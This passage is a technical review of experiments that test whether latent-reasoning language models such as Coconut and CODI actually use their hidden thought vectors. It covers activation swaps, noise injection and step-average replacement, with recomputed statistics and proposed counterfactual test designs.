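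The placeholder reading fits the accuracy figures, but the models had learned their latent steps on PrOntoQA, the logic puzzles about vumpuses and brimpuses, not on MMLU. Nothing in that training rewarded storing facts about law or biology in the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models gave almost the same answers on PrOntoQA without any vectors, so these models may have learned little about using the vectors even on their training task. Latent reasoning also worked badly outside its training data in at least one model, LLaMA 3. On a dataset of opinion questions, its text had an average perplexity (a measure of how improbable the wording is) of 238 after latent reasoning, compared with 11 for the model without Coconut training.

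Zhang and colleagues could have run the swap on a fairer model, the LLaMA 3 8B they had trained with Coconut on MMLU itself for a separate experiment on shortcuts. Its vectors would have been trained for the task being tested. A baseline in which the model answers directly, without latent vectors, would also have shown whether the vectors added any accuracy that a swap could remove.

The comparison with text has a different weakness, because written steps can name the answer, as in "so the correct option is B". A model that receives another question's steps may repeat the B. If it always copied the donor's letter, it would be right about 25% of the time and would change about 75% of its answers, assuming the four letters are about equally common. LLaMA 2 and Falcon come very close to both numbers. Random guessing would produce the same numbers, so they don't establish copying. But since copying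 could explain it, a large drop in accuracy under swapped text is poor evidence that the model normally reasons through its text step by step. A better comparison would cut off the donor's text before it mentions an option.

The changed-answer column complicates the claim that the vectors do nothing. LLaMA 3 went from 609 right answers to 610, but 179 of its answers changed. As many as 89 questions could have gone from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right. Falcon got 34 fewer questions right, with 231 answers changed. Even if all 231 changes were between right and wrong answers, the paired test gives $34/\sqrt{231}\approx2.2$, which is significant at the usual 5% level. Falcon's vectors therefore seem to have contributed a little to its accuracy.

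Some of the changes may come from the scoring. In latent mode the models often didn't follow the required answer format, so Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to work out which option each output meant. A repeat run without a swap, scored the same way, would show how many answers change anyway.

### The same kind of result with the opposite reading

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* transplants the whole latent sequence from one problem into another. This changed only 2.5% of answers, whereas transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0%. The vectors look even more like placeholders here than in Zhang and colleagues' results, yet the paper presents the outcome as successful "plan transfer" because its directional score, which measures shifts towards the donor problem's answer, was higher for vectors (48.3%) than for text (30.0%).

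The score is weak evidence for that conclusion. If it is the share of problems in which the donor's answer became more likely, a transplant with no effect would score about 50%. The average log-probability of the target answer also fell by only 0.05 with transplanted vectors, compared with 4.51 with transplanted text. Removing all the vectors changed 10.7% of the answers, four times as many as the transplant did. On some problems, the model's answer seems to have depended on having something in those positions, but vectors from another problem usually worked just as well.

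These disagreements are hard to avoid with random donors, because the test doesn't say in advance which answer would count as a transfer.

### A worked example with a chosen donor

A tester can get a definite prediction by choosing a donor that differs from the recipient in one intermediate value. Cywinski and colleagues' template about the team that recruits new members can serve as an example. Take these two versions:

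- In the recipient problem, the team has 3 members and recruits 2, then each recruits 4. The steps are 3 + 2 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20 and 5 + 20 = 25.
- In the donor problem, the team has 4 members and recruits 3, then each recruits 2. The steps are 4 + 3 = 7, 7 × 2 = 14 and 7 + 14 = 21.

In their CODI model, the third vector holds the first intermediate value and the fifth holds the second, so each possible swap makes its own prediction:

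| What the tester moves | Calculation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---:|
| Nothing | 5 + 20 | 25 |
| Third vector | 7 × 4 = 28, then 7 + 28 | 35 |
| Third vector, but the final sum uses the old 5 | 7 × 4 = 28, then 5 + 28 | 33 |
| Third vector, with the fifth held at its original value | 7 + 20 | 27 |
| Fifth vector | 5 + 14 | 19 |
| Third and fifth vectors | 7 + 14 | 21 |

The answer 35 is informative because it is not the answer to either problem, and the model has to combine the donor's 7 with the recipient's 4 to reach it. A model that did not use the vector would answer 25, and one that copied the donor's result would answer 21. An answer of 33 would also show that the model used the 7, but only for the multiplication. It could have got the original 5 for the final addition by adding 3 and 2 from the question again.

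A second donor problem serves as the control. Suppose a team has 1 member and recruits 4, then each member recruits 3 more, which gives 5 members, 15 new recruits and a total of 20. The donor's third vector should carry the same 5 as the recipient's, so swapping it in should not change the answer. If the answer changes anyway, either the vector carries something besides the 5, or any vector from another problem disturbs the model.

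Before running the test, the tester should check that each explanation predicts a different answer, because a bad choice of numbers can make two of them predict the same one. Afterwards, the tester should count separately how often the model gives the original answer, the predicted answer, the donor's answer and any other answer. The baseline is how often the undisturbed model gives the predicted answer, since it will sometimes give that number by mistake.

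*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) applies this design to an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in a task where the test can track a known piece of information, a person's name. The model first names a person and then looks up that person's locker code in a list. Suppose the name is Ana in the recipient problem and Ben in the donor problem, and the two problems have different lists. If the model uses the transplanted name, it should give Ben's code from the *recipient's* list, which is not the normal answer to either problem.

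The model gave the predicted code in 71 of 128 cases after the transplant and in 12 without it. The donor's own answer appeared in only 11, up from 5. Of the 72 outputs that changed, 59 changed to the predicted code. Replacing the stored keys and values at the transplanted position with averages did less damage than these results might suggest, since the model still got 69 of 128 right, down from 100. The model could still reach the answer by other routes, so this replacement understated how much the position could control the answer.

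### Swapping intermediate values in CODI

For most of their experiments, Cywinski and colleagues made 1,000 prompts by filling their templates with numbers from 1 to 10. For the swaps, they averaged the vectors of several problems that had the same intermediate value. Averaging over problems with an intermediate value of 14, for instance, should keep the 14 and blur the rest. But the model has never produced exactly this averaged vector, so the test loses some of the advantage of a natural donor.

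The 200-prompt test, in which accuracy fell at the third and fifth vectors, also included the same-value control. Replacing either vector with an average from problems with the same intermediate value didn't change accuracy. The replacements that lowered accuracy were also averages of real vectors, so the difference most likely came from the values they carried.

Cywinski and colleagues then checked whether the answer changed to the predicted number, but only when replacing the fifth vector. In the example above, this means replacing the recipient's 20 with a 14 and looking for 19. The model almost never gave the predicted answer when left undisturbed, and rarely gave it with a random vector. It gave that answer much more often with averaged vectors, whether they came from the same template or from different ones. The different-template result is more interesting because a 14 from a story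 about something else had to work as a 14 in the story about the team.

The predicted answer appeared in only a minority of cases, a rate Cywinski and colleagues describe as not very high. They point out that they changed one vector while the whole prompt still supported the original answer. When the answer didn't change, the model may have recomputed the 20 from the question or never used the fifth vector. The test shows that the value in the vector can influence the answer, but not that it usually determines it.

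To reduce the influence of the question, the researchers removed its numbers by averaging the model's internal activations at the number positions across 50 versions of each template with different numbers. The prompt still described a team that recruits people, but not how many. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. It recovered to about 20% when they put the original thought vectors back in, and to about the same level when they used averaged vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values. Averaged vectors from problems with different intermediate values did not restore any accuracy.

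This is stronger evidence than the single swap. With the numbers removed from the question, the model could get them only from the vectors, and the averages worked as well as the originals despite having little else in common with the problem. The templates may partly explain why the recovery stopped at 20%. The team's last sum needs only the two intermediate values, but a problem whose last step used a number from the question couldn't be solved without that number.

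### What exactly gets moved

A thought vector reaches later tokens only through the cache, so Ding, Huang and Yang (2026, *SCIT*) tested the parts of the cache separately, mainly in a CODI model based on GPT-2. In their example, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13. In the donor problem, she keeps 11 red and 8 blue, for a total of 19. They counted a transfer when the donor's answer, 19, became the most probable of four or five candidates.

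At the last step, moving the current hidden state together with the latent positions' stored values in the last four of GPT-2's twelve layers transferred the answer in 99% of cases. Moving the keys alone or the current hidden state alone did little. This is consistent with Cywinski and colleagues' results for earlier vectors, because swapping a hidden state near the end of the loop leaves the earlier steps' cache intact, and the model can still read the original numbers there.

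However, the donor's own answer in this test is 19 as well, so the 99% can't distinguish a transferred intermediate value from a transferred result. Ding and colleagues used three more donors to narrow this down:

| Donor | Share of cases in which 19 won (%) |
|---|---:|
| Exact counterfactual: 11 red and 8 blue | 98.8 |
| Same answer by different working | 40.0 |
| Also 11 red and 8 blue, but from different starting numbers | 32.5 |
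| 11 red but a different number of blue balls | 17.5 |

Chance is 20% to 25%. A donor with the right answer wasn't enough, nor was one with the right intermediate values. Ding and colleagues infer that the cache carried information specific to the donor problem rather than an 11 that the model could reuse in another. The last row resembles the worked example, and the prediction failed there. But the swap also moved whatever the donor's latent positions contained about its blue balls, so the model may have used the donor's numbers throughout. Moving only one early vector, as in the example, would better test whether the model can combine the 11 with the recipient's 8.

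Swap results can also depend on the particular trained model, so a result from one model shouldn't be generalized to the whole method. Ding and colleagues trained three new CODI models of the same kind, all highly accurate. Swapping the values in layers 8 and 9, the most effective layers in the original model, transferred the answer in only 5% to 14% of cases, compared with about 90% in the original. In Llama models with 8 billion parameters, swapping the latent positions had no effect, while swapping the question's keys and values transferred the answer every time on the main arithmetic task.

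Liang and Pan found that a value can also be read from positions where a swap has no effect. They trained a three-layer CODI model on short calculations in which each step multiplies the previous result by the next number and adds 1, wrapping round after 49. With inputs 3, 4 and 2, the intermediate value is 13 and the answer is 27. Starting from 5 instead of 3 gives 21 and 43. They swapped internal activations between problems like these, which have the same last number but different intermediate values.

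The intermediate value could be decoded at all six latent steps, but swaps changed the answer mainly at the start marker and the first two latent steps, and had no effect at the later ones. Someone who used only decoding to choose a position could have swapped the fifth step, seen no change and concluded that the model didn't use the value, when it had already read it from an earlier position.

### Swaps on graph search

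In graph search, the model has to find out which nodes it can reach from a starting node by following links, and a useful thought vector might represent several possibilities at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proposes that the vector at step $i$ is a weighted mixture of all the nodes within $i$ links of the start. In its measurements, the vectors were more similar to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of other nodes, and most similar to those of the frontier nodes, which the search had just reached.

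Ștefănescu (2026), in *Read, Replace, Never Rewrite*, tested this idea with three kinds of intervention on a two-layer model. She trained the model from scratch to decide which of two candidates is reachable, and she preregistered the main analysis plans.

*Reading* confirmed the earlier measurements. A score computed from the vector ranked a frontier node above another node with a probability of 0.998. The vectors were also necessary. Without them, performance dropped by 42.9 points, which brings a nearly perfect model close to guessing in a task with two options.

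*Rewriting* meant editing a single branch of the search inside a vector. If the vector is a mixture of nodes, removing one node should make the model treat that branch as unreachable. The edits had no effect at any step except the last. This was true for all of Ștefănescu's prespecified representations of the branch, and even when she removed the largest linear subspace associated with it.

*Replacing* meant transplanting the complete thoughts from another problem, the donor. When the donor had a different graph structure, the model's answer changed to the donor's, and the score fell by 91.7 points. If the transplant had only broken the vectors, the model would have guessed, and the score would have fallen by about 50 points. A drop of more than 90 points means the model picked the wrong candidate almost every time, so it must have been following the donor's thoughts.

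When the two problems differed only in which candidate was correct, the transplant had no effect. Ștefănescu concludes that the vectors carry the structure of the search and that the model picks the answer only at the end. A tester who had used only this second type of donor might have called the vectors placeholders. The repository describes the label-swap test as registered, but the script for the structural transplants has "explore" in its name, which suggests that this part came later and should be replicated.

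These results differ sharply from those on ProsQA, another reachability problem, where Coconut on GPT-2 gave the same answers without its vectors. Aswal and colleagues found that removing the thoughts on graph problems made a meaningful difference to only one of the models they compared. One likely reason is that a two-layer model can't follow many links in one pass, so it has to use the latent loop, whereas GPT-2 has twelve layers and may be able to finish a short search before the loop begins.

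### Moving reasoning into a direct-answer run

The reverse test adds reasoning to a run that lacks it. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, did this with written reasoning in two ordinary models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They let a model solve a GSM8K problem in text and saved its hidden states. Then they asked the model for only the answer, replaced the hidden state at the last position of the prompt with one from the reasoning run, and let the model continue.

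Without reasoning, the two models got 8.7% and 19.8% of the problems right. With a transplanted state, at least one attempt gave the correct answer on 99.5% and 99.7% of them, including many that the model had got wrong in text. But the researchers made many attempts per problem, trying every token of the written reasoning at about half the layers. For a 100-token solution in a 32-layer model, that is about 1,600 attempts. For a typical group of layers, only 20% to 34% of the individual transplants worked.

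A control experiment replaced each state in the successful transplants with a random vector of the same length. The answer was still correct in 20.7% of these cases, so most of the successes depended on the content of the state.

It is less clear what that content was. After the transplant, the model could write freely and often wrote out a full solution. States taken from verbs and names worked better than states taken from numbers, which tended to make the model give a short, wrong answer. A state from the word "eats" may therefore have prompted the model to start reasoning without containing any part of the solution. Mehrafarin and colleagues took every state from the same question the model then had to answer. Using states from a different question would test whether the states only prompt reasoning, because they could still do that but would carry the wrong numbers.

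For thought vectors, the tester can prevent written reasoning by inserting the marker that opens the answer and allowing only a number. The vectors then have to supply what the written reasoning would have, as they did when Cywinski and colleagues removed the numbers from the question.

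## When arithmetic accuracy survives

Latent reasoning models often still solve arithmetic problems after their latent vectors have been corrupted. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models have a shortcut from the question to the answer. The models probably do have one, but that doesn't show the vectors were unused, since corrupting them may have caused the drop in accuracy.

### Four methods under strong noise

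Cui and colleagues tested Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, each on GPT-2 and on Llama-3.2-1B. They let the latent loop finish, added noise at σ = 100 (over 100 times as long as the vectors), and had the model write its answer. SIM-CoT here means the version built on CODI, which did better than the one built on Coconut. They also put noise into the last token before the answer in an ordinary written-reasoning model, which then got almost nothing right. These are the accuracies in per cent:

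| Base model | Method | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA, clean | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 36.97 | 20.61 | 99.40 | 99.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 55.57 | 27.45 | 100.00 | 99.60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SIM-CoT | 56.03 | 10.08 | 100.00 | 97.60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CoLaR | 25.23 | 3.32 | 98.20 | 60.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written steps | 61.74 | 0.03 | 90.60 | 0.40 |
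| GPT-2 | Coconut | 34.09 | 3.79 | 97.80 | 89.00 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 43.59 | 8.87 | 80.80 | 80.80 |
| GPT-2 | SIM-CoT | 42.23 | 7.05 | 80.60 | 75.60 |
| GPT-2 | CoLaR | 18.44 | 2.84 | 77.52 | 46.80 |
| GPT-2 | Written steps | 43.56 | 0.08 | 81.00 | 0.00 |

(The text of the paper puts Coconut's clean GSM8K score on Llama at around 34%. The table has 36.97%, and 34.09% is the GPT-2 score, so the text probably mixes up the two rows.)

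It is unclear which vectors Cui and colleagues added noise to. They write that they add it to "the embedding corresponding to the latent token". Literally, that means one vector, presumably the last, and they also disturbed a single token in the written-reasoning model. But the phrase could equally mean all the latent positions. The code would show which is right, but OpenTrain AI, a site that catalogues code for research papers, lists none for this paper.

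How many vectors received noise matters for the shortcut claim. If only the last one did, the answer tokens could still read intermediate results from the keys and values of the earlier, clean vectors. In the early-stopping test, CODI's answer on Llama stopped changing after 2.3 of six vectors on average, so on many problems the clean vectors would be enough, and accuracy could survive without any shortcut. If all the vectors received noise, the surviving answers are much harder to explain without a shortcut. In both cases, the loop had already ended, so the noise could not build up from step to step as it did in the test by Zou and colleagues.

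### Does weak supervision make the shortcut larger?

Cui and colleagues make a second claim, that the shortcut is larger in models whose training constrains the vectors weakly (Coconut and CODI) than in those whose training constrains them strongly (SIM-CoT and CoLaR). To test the claim on arithmetic, one can divide each noisy GSM8K score by the clean one:

| Method | Supervision of the vectors | Accuracy kept on Llama (%) | Accuracy kept on GPT-2 (%) |
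|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coconut | weak | 56 | 11 |
| CODI | weak | 49 | 20 |
| SIM-CoT | strong | 18 | 17 |
| CoLaR | strong | 13 | 15 |

The claim fits Llama well. On GPT-2, Coconut has the weakest supervision and keeps the smallest share of its accuracy. Cui and colleagues rely on this result when they choose Coconut on GPT-2 with GSM8K for a later experiment because its shortcut behaviour is the weakest.

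CODI and SIM-CoT make the fairest comparison, because this version of SIM-CoT is CODI with an added decoder loss. After the noise, CODI on Llama solved 362 of the 1,319 problems and SIM-CoT solved 133, a gap far too large to be chance. On GPT-2, CODI solved 117 and SIM-CoT solved 93. If we treat those two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the 1.8-point difference is about −0.2 to 3.9, so the difference could be chance. The decoder loss was therefore associated with a much lower score after noise on Llama and perhaps no difference on GPT-2. The models may also differ in how long they trained. For the models they trained themselves, Cui and colleagues used 20 passes over the data for CODI and 40 for SIM-CoT.

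Results on ProsQA provide little support for the claim. SIM-CoT lost 2.4 points on Llama and 5.0 on GPT-2, both less than the 8.8 points that weakly supervised Coconut lost on GPT-2. Only CoLaR lost a lot on both base models, and it had also failed when it ran no latent steps.

*CALR* reports a counterexample, DLR-SFT, a visual reasoner whose discrete latent codes were directly supervised. Its accuracy was 0.53 with its own codes, 0.52 with random ones and 0.51 with none. Hiding the question from the part of the model that writes the answer reduced accuracy to 0.01. So the model had learned to produce the supervised codes but answered from the question. This kind of supervision determines what the latent positions contain, but whether the answer uses that content depends on a separate part of training.

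*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) suggests that the direct route may come from training by stages or by distillation, which can move the written reasoning into the model's weights. The model then needs neither the text nor the vectors to get from question to answer. If that is right, SIM-CoT should have the direct route too, since it keeps CODI's distillation. Running SIM-CoT on Llama with no latent steps would test this. If it scored about as well as CODI does without latent steps, its low score under noise would reflect damage from the noise rather than the lack of a direct route.

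### The attention examples and a changed training recipe

The attention evidence consists of two examples. Coconut attended mainly to the question in the ProsQA example and mainly to thought positions in the GSM8K example. The ProsQA puzzle asks whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. Eva is a zumpus, every zumpus is a jompus, every jompus is a terpus, and every terpus is a gerpus. A model could answer without following this chain, because every statement that leads to boompus concerns Tom or storpuses, and nothing connects Eva to either.

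The GSM8K problem is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18 a day. This is the only attention example from arithmetic, and it suggests that the model is not using a shortcut.

In their Appendix B, Cui and colleagues try to remove the shortcut from ProsQA by changing how they train Coconut. They make two changes.

1. Later stages reuse examples from earlier stages. At stage $k$, the share of examples from stage $i$ is proportional to $i+1$, so at stage 3 the stages from 0 to 3 supply 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. This keeps the model in practice at connecting a few vectors with the written steps that follow them.
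2. In the early stages, the loss after the thought vectors covers only the next reasoning step. Ordinary Coconut also learns from the remaining steps and the answer, which gives it many chances to learn a direct mapping from question to answer.

The first change is worth having for its own sake, since it raised Coconut's clean accuracy on arithmetic with GPT-2 from 34.09% to 41.06%. On ProsQA, they tested each change with noise (accuracy in per cent):

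| Training | Clean | Noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary Coconut | 97.80 | 97.80 |
| With reused examples | 97.40 | 94.80 |
| With next-step loss | 93.60 | 93.80 |
| With both | 93.60 | 4.40 |

Cui and colleagues take the collapse in the last row as a sign that the two changes together removed the shortcut. But accuracy fell to 4.40%, and a model that had only lost information would still get about 50% by guessing. The model either picked the wrong option almost every time or, more likely, wrote something that was neither option. It had become very sensitive to noise in its vectors, but the test doesn't show whether it depended on their content. Replacing the vectors with step averages, or with vectors from another puzzle, would be more informative. If the model needs the content, accuracy should fall to about 50%.

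The first row is also odd. Its clean score matches that of Coconut on GPT-2 in the main results, but its noisy score is 97.80%, compared with 89.00% there. The difference is 44 puzzles, which is larger than the effect of either change by itself.

### Measured against direct answering

CODI on Llama kept half of its arithmetic accuracy, which sounds like a lot until one asks how many of those problems it could have solved without latent steps. With the scores of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's direct-answer models as the floors (30.1% with Llama and 16.8% with GPT-2), the floor-corrected losses on GSM8K are:

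| Base model | Method | Points lost to noise | Clean score minus floor | Floor-corrected loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 16.36 | 6.87 | 2.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 28.12 | 25.47 | 1.10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SIM-CoT | 45.95 | 25.93 | 1.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CoLaR | 21.91 | −4.87 | – |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 30.30 | 17.29 | 1.75 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 34.72 | 26.79 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 | SIM-CoT | 35.18 | 25.43 | 1.38 |
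| GPT-2 | CoLaR | 15.60 | 1.64 | – |

Every usable value is above 1. Noise lowered the accuracy of CODI on Llama by 28 points, more than its 25-point advantage over direct answering, so it removed everything the latent steps had added. The model still scores 27.45% under noise because it can solve many problems directly from the question. The vectors weren't necessary for that score, since the direct-answer model reached 30% without any.

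The table also changes how to interpret the supervision claim. CODI and SIM-CoT both lost at least their full latent gain on Llama. They differ in how far they fell below the floor, which depends on both how well a model handles corrupted input and how well it answers directly.

CODI's value of 1.10 is not reliably different from 1. Its noisy score is 2.7 points below the floor, and the 95% interval for that gap is about −0.8 to 6.1 points. Coconut's 2.38 on Llama is clearly above 1 but imprecise, because its latent gain is small. Sampling error in the floor alone gives a range of about 1.8 to 3.7. CoLaR has no usable value, because its clean score is below the floor on Llama and only 1.6 points above it on GPT-2.

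A more serious limitation is that the noisy and clean scores come from one paper and the floors from another, whose models were trained differently. This matters little for CODI on Llama, because the model's own score with no latent steps gives about the same floor. It matters much more on GPT-2. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from their GPT-2 models, Coconut fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI from 41.8% to 25.6%. With those floors, Coconut's loss drops from 1.75 to 1.15 and CODI's rises from 1.30 to 1.93. CODI then has the larger loss, but both stay above 1.

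(A third model in the same test is a warning about this kind of floor. Aswal and colleagues trained a Coconut variant that sometimes saw examples from other stages. Without its thoughts it *improved*, from 30.8% to 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of their written-reasoning model. It may simply have written out its steps instead.)

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also ran a cleaner version of the whole comparison, with the clean score, the disrupted score and the floor all from one paper. They replaced each thought vector with its step average, computed over the validation problems, which is a more familiar input for the model than noise at σ = 100. The accuracies are in per cent, and the last column follows from them:

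| Base model | Method | Clean | With step averages | Direct-answer floor | Floor-corrected loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 35.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 56.0 | 31.0 | 30.1 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 33.1 | 7.1 | 16.8 | 1.60 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.2 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 1.24 |

Both Llama models fell almost exactly to the floor. This is probably the best evidence that their vectors carry information about the particular problem, and that this information accounts for about the whole gain over direct answering. It also suggests why Coconut lost so much accuracy under noise. Coconut on Llama scored 29.9% with step averages, while a similar model scored 20.6% with noise, so about nine points of the loss under noise probably came from damage to the model's ability to answer at all.

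The GPT-2 models fell well below the floor even with step averages. Coconut's 7.1% is close to the 7.7% that Aswal and colleagues measured with no thoughts, so the separately trained floor may be too high for it. That explanation doesn't fit CODI, which scored 25.6% with no thoughts and only 10.7% with average ones. Perhaps the average vectors resemble completed calculations closely enough that the model takes its numbers from them, whereas with no vectors it uses the numbers in the question. Swapping in vectors from a chosen donor could test this, because the wrong answers should then be based on the donor's numbers.

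Even a floor-corrected loss of exactly 1 doesn't show how the undisturbed model solved the easy problems. CODI might normally solve a two-step problem through its vectors and, as Aswal and colleagues warn, switch to another circuit only when those vectors fail.

### ProsQA had no latent gain to lose

Coconut on Llama scored 99.40% on ProsQA both with and without noise, which is 497 of 500 puzzles each time. Only a puzzle that was wrong in at least one of the two runs can have changed its answer, so at most six did. The limit is much looser for CODI on GPT-2, which scored 80.80% both times. It got 96 puzzles wrong in each run, so up to 192 answers could have changed and cancelled out in the total.

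To look for effects too small to change an answer, Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured the probability of the model's final answer. On both sets of logic puzzles, it averaged close to 1 regardless of how many vectors they allowed the model. On arithmetic, it rose as the model got more vectors. Using step averages changed accuracy on the puzzles by at most 0.2 points in any of the four models.

So the shortcut explanation is right for ProsQA, where the case for it is much stronger than on arithmetic. Cui and colleagues suggest that surface cues are easier to exploit in ProsQA because its puzzles have simpler and more repetitive structures.

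ProsQA also gives a rough idea of how much harm the noise itself does. Coconut on GPT-2 lost 8.8 points under noise, but a similar model lost nothing when step averages replaced its latent vectors, so the 8.8-point drop is very unlikely to come from lost reasoning. On arithmetic, the harm from noise itself may be larger or smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

### Other reasons why accuracy might survive

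Accuracy can survive a disruption to the latent vectors for reasons other than a shortcut. Each of these explanations predicts a different result, and most of the checks take little effort.

| Explanation | Check | What happens if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly from the question | Run the same model with no latent steps | It solves largely the same problems as after the disruption |
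| The noise is too weak | Measure the cosine with the original vector, then add more noise | Accuracy goes on falling |
| Several steps hold the same information | Disturb all the vectors together | Accuracy falls much further than with one |
| The change comes too late | Compare the answer's probabilities with the clean run, then disturb an earlier step | The probabilities are identical, or accuracy falls only with the earlier change |
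| Changed answers cancel out | Compare the answers problem by problem | Many answers change in both directions |

Weak noise can't explain Cui and colleagues' arithmetic results at whichever positions they disturbed. Accuracy fell, so the change can't have come entirely too late either. Redundancy is still possible because it isn't established whether the noise went into one vector or all of them, and Li and colleagues found links in Coconut that skip the middle steps. Cancellation is unlikely to explain the surviving score, because a wrong number rarely becomes the right one by luck. CODI on Llama solved 733 problems before the noise and 362 after it, so at least 371 answers changed.

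*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) interprets a surviving score in the opposite way, though the strength of its noise is harder to judge. Its system, NF-CoT, writes short Python programs after a latent stage. As the noise grew from σ = 0 to 3, the share of problems solved on the coding benchmark HumanEval fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%, a drop of about four of its 164 problems. The paper takes this as a sign that the latent space is smooth, so that small disturbances lead to different but equally good programs. The wording of the programs did change much more than their correctness.

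But by then the cosine with the original vectors had fallen to 0.116. Random noise has to be about 8.6 times as long as the vectors to lower it that far, so the disturbance was no longer small. Accuracy should collapse once the original vector is gone if the explanation is a smooth space, but stay up if it is a shortcut. The flat curve at such a low cosine therefore fits a shortcut at least as well, and a run with no latent stage would help decide between them. If the model still solved about 84%, the latent stage would be influencing how the programs look but adding almost nothing to how many work.

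Hiding the question from the answer tokens, as *CALR* does, is a stronger check for the direct route than removing the latent steps, since it makes a direct answer impossible. A large fall in accuracy only suggests that the model relied on this route, though, because the model has never had to answer without seeing the question and the change may break it.

The other check is to insert the vectors from a matched problem and see whether the answer follows them. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* calls these matched problems twins and counts how often the answer to the original question becomes the twin's. Harder twins often produce incorrect thoughts, so the model may follow the inserted vectors to a wrong number. A tester who looks only for the twin's correct answer will then record a failure, even though the model used the vectors. It is better to use twins that the model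 solves on its own, or to compare against the answer it actually gives to the twin.

### Splitting the results by problem

A surviving score of 27% is an average over problems of very different difficulty. A one-step problem may need no latent steps, while the problem about the 600 employees involves four calculations. Splitting the results by the number of calculations, and by whether the model solves the problem without latent steps, would show which kinds of problems it still gets right.

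The totals in the following table are CODI's on Llama, with its score for no latent steps rounded to 30%. The division into groups is invented:

| Arithmetic steps | Problems | Right, clean | Right, no latent steps | Right, noise | Accuracy kept (%) | Floor-corrected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–2 | 400 | 320 | 270 | 260 | 81 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 400 | 240 | 96 | 80 | 33 | 1.11 |
| 4 or more | 519 | 173 | 30 | 22 | 13 | 1.06 |
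| All | 1,319 | 733 | 396 | 362 | 49 | 1.10 |

In this example, the direct route explains all the accuracy that survives. As problems get longer, the share of accuracy kept drops from 81% to 13%, but the floor-corrected loss hardly changes, because the noisy score stays just below the score with no latent steps in every group. If redundant vectors were responsible instead, the noisy score would be well above the score with no latent steps, especially on long problems, where the model can do least from the question alone.

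The totals could match even if the problems solved were different, so the tester should also check the overlap. If the 362 problems solved under noise were independent of the 396 solved without latent steps, about 109 would be in both groups by chance. If the direct route explains the accuracy under noise, nearly all 362 should be among the 396. Some overlap above chance is expected anyway, because easy problems are easy under any condition. Comparing problems with the same number of steps removes much of that effect.

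Counting the steps takes some care. In 125 of the 1,319 GSM8K-Aug test problems, the last step of the listed solution doesn't give the listed answer. The model may also take fewer steps than the solution lists. In an example from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The listed solution finds the total in four steps, including the subtotal 36 + 40 = 76. They decoded 36, 46 and 122 from Coconut's vectors, which suggests that the model skipped the subtotal and added all three numbers at the end. Some steps also don't depend on each other. In the problem about the 600 employees, the model can work out the promotions and the bonuses at the same time, so the longest chain has three steps, not four. The length of that chain is probably a better measure of how much the model needs its latent loop.

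*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) makes a split of this kind for ProsQA. Of 500 puzzles, a Coconut model answered 17 (3.4%) correctly with its latent vectors but incorrectly without them. Even on those 17, the model's probabilities didn't move along the chain one link at a time, unlike those of a written-reasoning model. Seventeen puzzles are too few for much further testing, and some may be in the set by chance.

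Arithmetic provides far more problems that a model solves only with its latent vectors. If CODI on Llama solves 733 problems with its vectors and about 396 without them, it must solve at least about 337 only with them. Those are the best problems for swapping tests, because on the others the model can reach the right answer whatever the vectors contain.

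## When accuracy falls, and why that is not proof either

A fall in accuracy does not prove that the model was using its thought vectors. A model might solve every problem directly from the question and never need those vectors. If a tester replaces one of them with a huge random vector, the model may still start getting problems wrong, because the new vector interferes with the computation that processes the question.

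### How a bad vector spoils the direct route

An answer token divides its attention among all earlier positions, and the weights add up to 1. Take an invented case in which it puts 90% of its weight on the question and 10% on a thought position that it doesn't need. Noise changes the key at that position, and the new key happens to match the query better. If the match score rises by 4, the weight on the thought position becomes

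$$\frac{0.1\,e^{4}}{0.9+0.1\,e^{4}}\approx0.86.$$

The question's share of the answer token's attention drops from 90% to 14%, and most of the attention now goes to noise. The question is still there, but the model can hardly use it. On another problem, the same noise might lower the noisy vector's attention score instead and do no harm.

Milder interventions can also produce vectors that never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of a disc of radius $r$ that contains all of a model's normal states. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is about 41% further from the centre than the edge of the disc. They prove that mixing coordinates in every possible combination produces points outside any shape except a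 box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on real models, and with all three, the edited states differed more from normal states than normal states differ from one another.

Averages have the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that Coconut's vectors form two clusters, so the average over all steps falls between them, where the model normally produces no vectors. Averaging each step separately avoids this particular problem.

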